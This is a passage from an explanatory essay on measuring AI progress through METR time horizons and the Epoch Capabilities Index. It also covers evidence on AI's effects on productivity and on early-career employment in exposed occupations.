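In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised set of 228 tasks, up from 170, with more than twice as many that take people at least eight hours. The table shows the doubling time for three starting dates.

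| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 are the same partly because METR could not retest the oldest models and reused their original results. On the revised tasks, the horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold each year. Moore's law also describes exponential growth, but AI's horizon has doubled roughly four to six times as fast as the number of components on a chip. The comparison is loose because a doubling of task length isn't a fixed increase in ability, whereas a doubling of transistors is a fixed increase in hardware.

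METR's revision of its test tasks made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster, although the models were the same. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and that the revised set is better overall.

METR then ran out of hard tasks. To locate a model's horizon, it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail, and none of its tasks would take a person more than 30 hours. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Mythos Preview, the last model in the series, was the first to land in this range, and METR gives no precise figure for it.

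The missing data do not mean that progress stopped. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days after Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 60 hours by December 2026, twice the length of METR's longest task. Longer tasks are expensive to create because someone has to do them to measure how long they take. Only five of the 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more have lengths based on timed attempts.

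### How precise are the horizons?

The margin of error is wide even for horizons below 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised tasks, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. One of the original study's main authors writes in METR (2026) that many readers overstate the precision of these measurements.

In a separate analysis, METR tested how much reasonable changes in method would alter the result for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the 15% or so of tasks that are publicly available cut the model's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, mostly because it had done unusually well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Fitting different curves to the data lowered the figure by up to 35%. A fifth of the expert estimates of task length are probably wrong by more than a factor of four. Correcting for such errors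 might lower the horizon by another 25% to 40%, though METR considers this correction very uncertain.

In one of these tests, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, better than it really did, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length.

When a measure doubles every four months, even a large error equals only a short period of progress. A 40% cut in Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, equals about three months. The errors matter more when judging whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, because most of them affect the newest models more than older ones.

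### A logistic ceiling that later models passed

The strongest statistical case for levelling off is Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, was 6 June 2025. They aimed to show that a plateau was plausible, and they accept that continued exponential growth is too.

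A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling, but the data allow a rough estimate. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

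Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fit, scored 289 minutes on the original tasks. Its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone could not rule out the ceiling. METR tested later models on revised tasks, which give several models longer horizons. Among the models METR retested, GPT-5's horizon rose the most, by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 320 minutes. Opus 4.6 scored 719 minutes, which METR's harshest combination of corrections would reduce to 309, just below the adjusted ceiling. But Mythos Preview scored above 960 minutes, three times the adjusted ceiling. Even with the wide margins of error, a ceiling of three to five hours no longer looks tenable.

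The logistic curve fitted so well partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured fit. They minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR minimises it in logarithms. A 10% error is about 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but only about half a minute for GPT-4, so after squaring, the newer model's error counts about a thousand times as much. The fit therefore depended mostly on the last few models and much less on the earlier years, when growth had been exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two fits this way is unfair.

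### Why a higher ceiling remains possible

A predicted ceiling that proved too low doesn't rule out a higher one. As with adoption curves, the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, which is why METR avoids fitting logistic curves to its series. A logistic curve that starts out alongside an exponential falls below it by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling that it has reached. At a horizon of 12 hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 hours is 6% below the exponential, and one with a ceiling of 2,000 hours is 0.6% below. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so neither gap would be visible.

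Even at its inflection point, a logistic curve is only 50% below the exponential it initially tracked. That gap is one doubling, or about four months of progress, so a plateau would become obvious only after it had begun.

The same problem affects more flexible statistical models. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, treats METR's tasks like questions in a school exam, estimating each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It fits four curves to ability over time. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means the horizon is growing exponentially. All four curves fit about equally well, but they give very different forecasts of when a model will have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a month.

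| Shape of ability over time | Meaning for the horizon | One-month horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential growth | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) |
| Power law | Faster than exponential | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) |
| S-curve | Growth that levels off | Almost never |

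The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure. The intervals in the table are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. Anyone who extrapolates the horizon to month-long tasks is assuming a shape for the curve that these data do not test.

The reanalysis also claims that METR greatly overstates AI models' 80% horizons, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time. That claim is much weaker. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suggested that the reanalysis had mistaken noise in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty.

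### Is a ten-minute task harder than a three-minute one?

A doubling of the horizon is easiest to interpret if a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve rises almost steadily, except for a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly more difficult for AI.

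The same proportional increase in the horizon can therefore mean different amounts of progress. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks they had held back, the curves predicted success better than METR's method did. The gains were largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of which date from before 2025.

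Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and their correction does not overturn it. Their method also estimates each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates are almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons, and closer to those logarithms than the corrected horizons are. METR's chart is therefore a good record of relative progress, but its labels in minutes and hours are less reliable. Nobody knows whether tasks that take humans more than 30 hours will keep getting harder for AI as they get longer, so a month-long horizon could be much easier or much harder to reach than the chart suggests.

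METR found similar exponential trends outside software, though the time horizons themselves differed widely. But Nguyen and Fithian note that for tasks that involve understanding videos, METR found only a weak relation between how long a task takes people and how likely AI is to succeed at it. Another study, they add, found the same across many kinds of office work. A time horizon has little meaning where that relation is weak.

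### The same progress on a linear scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human time altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

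Each benchmark has its own slope α, which depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models took both tests, much as ratings can compare chess players who have never met.

The units of capability are arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It finds that the best model's capability has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Among models without reasoning training, the best model's capability rose by 6 points a year.

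A straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon, measured in hours. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between their capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon, which explains 85% of the variation. By their conversion, a gain of 14 points a year on the current index multiplies the horizon roughly ninefold each year, doubling it in just under four months. At 6 points a year, the horizon would double about every nine months. The conversion is approximate because it uses capability scores from 2025, but it agrees reasonably well with METR's own doubling times.

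The index and the time horizon describe the same improvement in different units, and neither unit measures economic value. The index is therefore not evidence that AI progress is merely linear, nor is the time horizon evidence that AI becomes several times more capable each year. Both scales would show a complete halt. They would also both show the change of pace in 2024, because a steeper line on the index converts to a shorter doubling time in hours.

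Several analyses find that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. Three measures showed clear acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines predicted best overall, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures. None of the eight kinds of curve had a ceiling, so the test was better suited to detecting acceleration than a plateau.

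The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained reasoning models for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration might not be visible. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Progress may have been slower in work whose quality is harder to check.

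The date of the change is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues date it to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model, and estimate that progress nearly doubled in speed. But when they simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time.

### What it takes to keep the line straight

Steady gains on the index have required exponentially growing inputs. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues find that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points but costs far more than the previous one.

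Better algorithms account for the rest of the growth in capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, although their estimates for different model families range from no improvement to a factor of 50. If training compute had stayed fixed, better algorithms would still have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year on the study's original scale, a little over half of the actual rise of 0.55.

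The cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute because each operation has become cheaper. At that rate, if a leading model cost $100 million to train, its successor five years later would cost more than $50 billion. Companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets like this forever, and a shortage of chips could slow them sooner. If compute grew more slowly and algorithms did not improve faster to compensate, the index would also rise more slowly. Progress could then level off because it had become too expensive, even if no technical limit were near.

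Exponential growth in inputs is common, since the cumulative production of most earlier technologies also grew roughly exponentially. The change in 2024 is more surprising, because progress on the index more than doubled in speed while Epoch AI estimates a single growth rate for training compute over the whole period since 2020. But training compute doesn't include every input. Companies also began to let models use far more computation when answering questions, and put more effort into training by trial and error. The acceleration therefore doesn't establish that the same resources were producing more improvement.

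### Stacked curves in aircraft, chips and AI

A long exponential trend can be made up of successive S-curves, in which each technology levels off and a new one takes over. The trend continues only while engineers find each new technology in time. They did so for decades with chip density, but aircraft speed levelled off.

In 1939 a German propeller plane set a speed record of 755 kilometres an hour, and no other piston-engined aircraft beat it for 30 years. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Jet engines allowed speeds to keep rising, and in 1976 an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane set a jet aircraft record of about 3,530 kilometres an hour, which still stands. Faster flight remained physically possible, as rockets show, but few customers would pay for the fuel and put up with the noise. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as those of the 1960s.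 An engineer in 1960 who extrapolated from the previous 30 years would have greatly overestimated the speed of today's airliners.

Chip makers found more successors, replacing separate transistors with integrated circuits around 1960 and flat transistors with fin-shaped ones in the 2010s, with many smaller changes in between. Transistor density kept growing for decades, though more slowly than at first. Customers also kept finding uses for denser chips, while most air passengers had little use for supersonic flight.

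Ge and colleagues apply this idea to AI. In their second model, a language model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its gains from reasoning, each of which follows its own logistic curve. They also prove a more general result for a product of k such curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The curves' percentage growth rates add up, so if four curves each start out growing at rate r, their product starts out growing at 4r. As the curves level off one by one, its growth falls to about 3r, then 2r, then r, and finally zero. A fixed set of technologies can therefore produce years of rapid growth, but at a declining rate. To keep the rate constant, engineers must add a new technology whenever an old one levels off.

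AI capability began growing faster in 2024, so gains from reasoning more than offset whatever was levelling off. In Ge and colleagues' fit, basic ability passed its inflection point, after which growth slows, in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's series ended in May 2026, two months too early to show which curve is right.

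The Epoch Capabilities Index covers the first weeks of that period. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points on 9 June 2026, and no model had beaten it by 1 September, when Epoch AI last collected the data. By then the trend line was almost three points above the record. That shortfall is smaller than the margin of error on Claude Fable 5's score, and an earlier gap between records, from December 2024 to March 2025, lasted longer. It is too early to call this a plateau, especially since a November 2026 METR study using Anthropic's internal data found that progress at the company had sped up.

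## Has AI raised productivity yet, and is the delay a familiar one?

Output per hour worked in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the average annual growth since 1947 reported in the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), even though nearly half of American workers now use generative AI. Electricity and computers also spread for years before they raised productivity, so AI's effect may be similarly delayed.

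### The delays for motors and computers

Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in 1882, but electric motors did little for factory productivity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Longer shafts wasted more power, so owners packed their machines close together in buildings of several storeys. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts.

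The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order the product moved through them, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to scrap buildings and engines that still worked, and electricity from power companies became cheap only around the First World War. In the 1920s, annual growth in American manufacturing's total factor productivity (output relative to labour, machines and buildings combined) rose by about five percentage points. David calculates that the spread of motors can account for about half of that increase.

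Computers followed a similar course. Intel sold the first microprocessor in 1971 and IBM its first PC in 1981, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year until 2004. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) attribute this surge mainly to information technology. It began 24 years after the first microprocessor and 14 years after the IBM PC, and lasted less than a decade.

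### Why measured productivity can fall first

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a theory from this history in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When firms redesign work, retrain staff and write new software to use a new technology, much of that effort is investment, but statisticians do not count it as output because nobody sells it. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms reorganise, then rises steeply once the changes start to increase output, which gives the curve its J shape.

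Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods to redesign the work. After that, everyone produces 15% more.

| Year | What the staff do | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 100 produce goods | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 and 2 | 90 produce goods, 10 redesign the work | $90,000 | $100,000 |
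| 3 | All 100 produce goods in the new way | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, while the true gain is 15%. Part of that 15% is a return on the $2 million of staff time that the firm invested, but statisticians who never counted the investment will attribute the full 15% to total factor productivity.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting such computer-related investments would raise the level of American total factor productivity in 2017 by 15.9%. They had to infer the investments from stock-market values, which also move for other reasons. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by McElheran and colleagues, provides more direct evidence from manufacturers between 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell in the short run at plants that adopted AI, especially in older firms, while those that had adopted it earlier and survived grew faster.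 The study covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT, and adopting that kind of AI takes more reorganisation than using a chatbot. Economists can test whether generative AI follows the J-curve only if someone specifies when the upturn should arrive.

### Experiments on single tasks

The first experiments with generative AI found large gains on short, well-defined tasks:

- **Customer support.** In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Those with access resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, and the best agents hardly at all.
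- **Writing.** Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. It cut the time they took by 40% and raised graders' marks for quality by 18%.
- **Coding.** Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to build a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster. A later set of trials among nearly 5,000 programmers at three companies found a smaller gain of 26% in completed tasks.

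All of these studies used models that are now several generations old. They also tested people on work where AI had an advantage, because the tasks were brief or the workers were inexperienced.

In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The result applies to the tools of early 2025, but the gap between belief and measurement suggests that estimates based on asking people how much time they save may be unreliable.

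### Why METR's follow-up broke down

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part before (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved either group any time.

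METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

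For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, so the true average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

AI agents also made it unclear how many hours to count towards each task, because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that newer models do speed developers up, unlike those of early 2025, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to fill in the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. This estimate is a useful indication for the tools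 of late 2025, but it rests on guesses about people and tasks that nobody observed.

Speed is also an imperfect measure of value. Some developers told METR that they chose different tasks once they had agents, favouring those that AI does well. Someone who finishes three minor tasks in the time of one is faster but not three times as useful. METR therefore asked about speed and value separately in a later survey (2026).

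### From saved minutes to national output

The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* lists what economists need to know to get from tasks to the economy: how widely people use AI, how intensively, and how much it improves each task. The figures from Bick and colleagues' surveys for the second quarter of 2026 allow a rough calculation:

0.39 × 0.16 × 0.35 ≈ 0.022

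About 39% of workers use AI in a given week. Those workers use it for about 16% of their work time, and each hour of use saves them about 21 minutes. Multiplying these figures gives the 2.2% saving across all work hours that the surveys report. If workers turned all the saved time into equally valuable output, AI would have raised productivity by about 2.2% since ChatGPT's release. The saving was 1.4% in late 2024, so AI would recently have been adding about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

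There are good reasons to think this is too high. Workers may overestimate their savings, as METR's developers did. Faster work at one step may just lengthen the queue at the next. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time does not close more deals if the client still takes a week to read it. More than 80% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

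The figure could also be too low. It leaves out quality improvements and work that nobody would have attempted without AI. If an agent takes over a task completely, the task no longer appears in anyone's assisted hours. AI users also tend to earn more than other workers, so an hour they save is worth more than average.

How little people use AI at work currently limits the productivity gain more than how much it speeds up each task. People used AI in about 6.3% of all work hours. Even if AI eliminated those hours, the same output would still need 93.7% of the labour, so output per hour would rise by just under 7%.

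The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same kind of arithmetic for a ten-year forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", by Daron Acemoglu, estimates that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to use for 23% of those, and that it would cut the total cost of the tasks where they used it by 14.4%. Multiplying the three figures gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.1% a year. The inputs are now dated, because the cost saving comes from early experiments on customer support and writing, and the 23% comes from a study of image recognition at prices that have since fallen steeply. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula and got results from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68.

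BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that most private-sector economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 points to annual growth in output per hour. Anthropic, which sells AI, estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and lowered this to 1.0 to 1.2 a few months later. The consultancy Continuum Economics attributes part of the disagreement to assumptions about adoption, which optimists expect to reach 50%. In 2026, close to half of US workers used AI, but they used it for 6% of work hours.

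All of these calculations assume that AI does existing tasks more cheaply, and the history of electricity shows how much that assumption can leave out. Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) quotes engineers of the 1890s and 1900s who promised that motors would save factories 20% to 60% of their coal. They put power at only 1% to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so the saving came to 0.2% to 1.8% of that cost. Factories gained far more once they had been rebuilt. Acemoglu's method, applied to motors in 1900, would have estimated the direct savings correctly but greatly underestimated electricity's total effect. AI may not bring similar gains, but a low estimate of task savings doesn't rule them out.

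### What explains the recent pickup?

US labour productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it. The Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the latest official figures, which show average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, as output grew by 3.7% and hours worked by only 0.1%.

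The timing does not fit well with AI as the cause. The faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Productivity in the whole business sector grew by 3.0% in 2024 but only 2.2% in 2025, when far more people were using AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper from the US central bank, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the pickup mostly reflects earlier causes.

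Several other causes are plausible. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) cites research at the central bank that attributes much of the rise to investment and to heavier use of existing equipment and labour. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), economists point to weak hiring, which has held down hours worked while output grew. The Nightly reports that tighter immigration policy has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Their departure raises the average without making anybody more productive. If ten workers produce 50 units each and ninety produce 100 each, the average is 95. If two of the less productive workers leave, it rises to almost 96.

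Comparisons between industries offer some evidence that AI has raised productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But the sector includes companies that sell software and AI, so some of the growth may come from producing AI, which would be little evidence that AI benefits customers.

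Economists at the Kansas City Fed compared AI use with productivity growth across industries up to mid-2025. Where the share of firms using AI was ten percentage points higher, productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster. This is probably because industries that were already growing quickly also took up AI early. If AI had caused the difference, it would have added about one percentage point to national growth when only about 6% of firms used it, which is hard to believe. Differences in AI use explained less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry added to the pickup in national productivity growth, and manufacturing added more than the information sector despite using less AI. The industries with the weakest results, which together produce 64% of output, contributed nothing on balance.

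The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth. The estimate is 57% based on output per hour, but 21% based on total factor productivity. The two differ because companies have invested heavily, including in data centres, and workers with more equipment produce more per hour even if nothing is used more efficiently. Using only data up to 1997, the model gave similarly uncertain estimates for the computer boom, which was already under way.

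That parallel is encouraging but easy to overrate, because it relies on a past case in which a boom followed. Output per hour also jumped in 2009–10 and 2020, but neither jump lasted.

### How long could a real gain stay hidden?

Quarterly productivity figures are so erratic that a real improvement can take years to stand out. Between the start of 2024 and mid-2026, annualised growth in the business sector ranged from −1.0% to 5.2%, with a standard deviation σ of about 2 points. The average of n quarters has a standard error of σ/√n. A rise of Δ points in the trend therefore exceeds twice its standard error only after

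n = (2σ/Δ)²

quarters. The table applies this to the estimates above.

| Source of the estimate | Rise in annual growth, points | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 | Centuries |
| Most private-sector economists, per BMO | 0.1–0.3 | More than 40 |
| Workers' reported time savings | 0.5 | 16 |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.68 | 9 |
| Anthropic, revised | 1.0–1.2 | 3–4 |
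| The computer boom after 1995 | 1.5 | 2 |

These times are rough because the formula assumes that each quarter is independent and that the old trend is known exactly. It also leaves out revisions, which raised growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1% within three months. Still, the times show that the national figures are not yet enough to distinguish between most of the forecasts. The figures are evidence against a boom on the scale of the late 1990s having begun by 2024, because growth has averaged little more than 2% since then.

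Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI has produced measurable gains on individual tasks but no clear gain in national output. Electric motors and computers had not raised national productivity four years after their launch either, so the evidence is consistent with a similar delay for AI. It is equally consistent with an effect that stays small, or with a shorter delay, which could happen because AI needs no new factory buildings.

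The most informative measure will be total factor productivity in industries that use AI but do not make it, adjusted for how hard firms run their equipment and staff. If AI follows the computer's timetable, counted from the first mass-market product, this measure would start to rise quickly around 2036. If its annual growth from 2027 to 2030 is instead at least one percentage point higher than in the 2010s, and highest where AI assists the largest share of work hours, the delay will have been much shorter than those of electricity and the computer.

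## Are workers in exposed occupations losing jobs to AI?

AI has not put large numbers of Americans out of work. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, although hiring had stalled (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). The national rate can stay low while particular occupations lose jobs, so economists compare exposed occupations, where current AI can do or speed up many of the tasks, with other occupations. In the most closely watched data, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen behind in exposed occupations, while that of their older colleagues has not. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI has caused.

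### How researchers measure exposure

The most common measure rates tasks. Eloundou and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took the task lists that a US government database keeps for each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone and half if it would need extra software:

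β = E1 + 0.5·E2

E1 is the share of tasks that the model could speed up alone, and E2 is the share that would need extra software. β is E1 plus half of E2, so an occupation with 20 tasks, eight of the first kind and six of the second, has a β of 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. A high score means that AI could save time, but employers may still need as many people, because cheaper work can attract more customers.

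Other measures record actual use. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with the chatbot Claude to occupational tasks and sorts the conversations by whether the user hands the task over to Claude (automating use) or works on it with Claude (complementary use).

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports little correlation between exposure ratings and records of AI use, partly because coding dominates Claude's traffic. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. A study's results can therefore depend on which measure it uses.

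### What the "Canaries" study found

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranks occupations by β and divides them into quintiles.

The study finds no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young workers in exposed jobs had kept pace with their peers, their employment would be at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%:

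0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

The study's headline figure is a shortfall of 19%, compared with 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% measures how far young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell relative to less exposed ones, not the share of young workers who lost a job. Because employment in less exposed occupations grew, there would have been a 9% shortfall even if employment in exposed occupations had stayed level. A graduate who becomes a care worker because nobody is hiring junior programmers also counts twice, lowering employment in exposed occupations and raising it in less exposed ones. In November 2022, exposed occupations employed about 57 of every 100 workers in this age group. They lost about six of those jobs, while less exposed occupations gained about four, so the group's total employment fell by only 1.9%.

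Such a large gap barely affects the overall figures because the group is small. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results monthly, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in its sample in November 2022. The shortfall therefore comes to about 0.9% of all jobs:

0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.009

Among software developers and customer service representatives, employment has dropped noticeably for the youngest workers and grown for those in their late thirties and older. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, employment has grown fastest for the youngest workers.

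### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. But a gap in hiring between the two groups opened after 2022.

A firm can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone. If it employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, and 40% of the group leave or turn 26 each year, it needs 40 recruits a year to keep the number steady. If it hires only 36 a year, the group shrinks to 96 after one year and eventually settles at 90. The firm's annual hiring rate is then back to 40% of the group, even though it employs ten fewer young workers.

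Tucker (2026), in the US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, used official records to study workers aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state groups most exposed to AI, employment of these workers fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Their hiring rate, which is the number of hires relative to employment, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because fewer of them were employed.

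The type of AI use seems to matter more than the amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included automating use, complementary use and total use of Claude in the same regression. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automating use. This effect shrank steadily with age. Complementary use was not clearly linked to employment growth among young workers, but it was linked to slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

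A possible explanation is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because the link between codified knowledge and slow job growth is no longer statistically significant once researchers account for education.

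Pay has hardly changed. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, although the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

### Could something else explain the gap?

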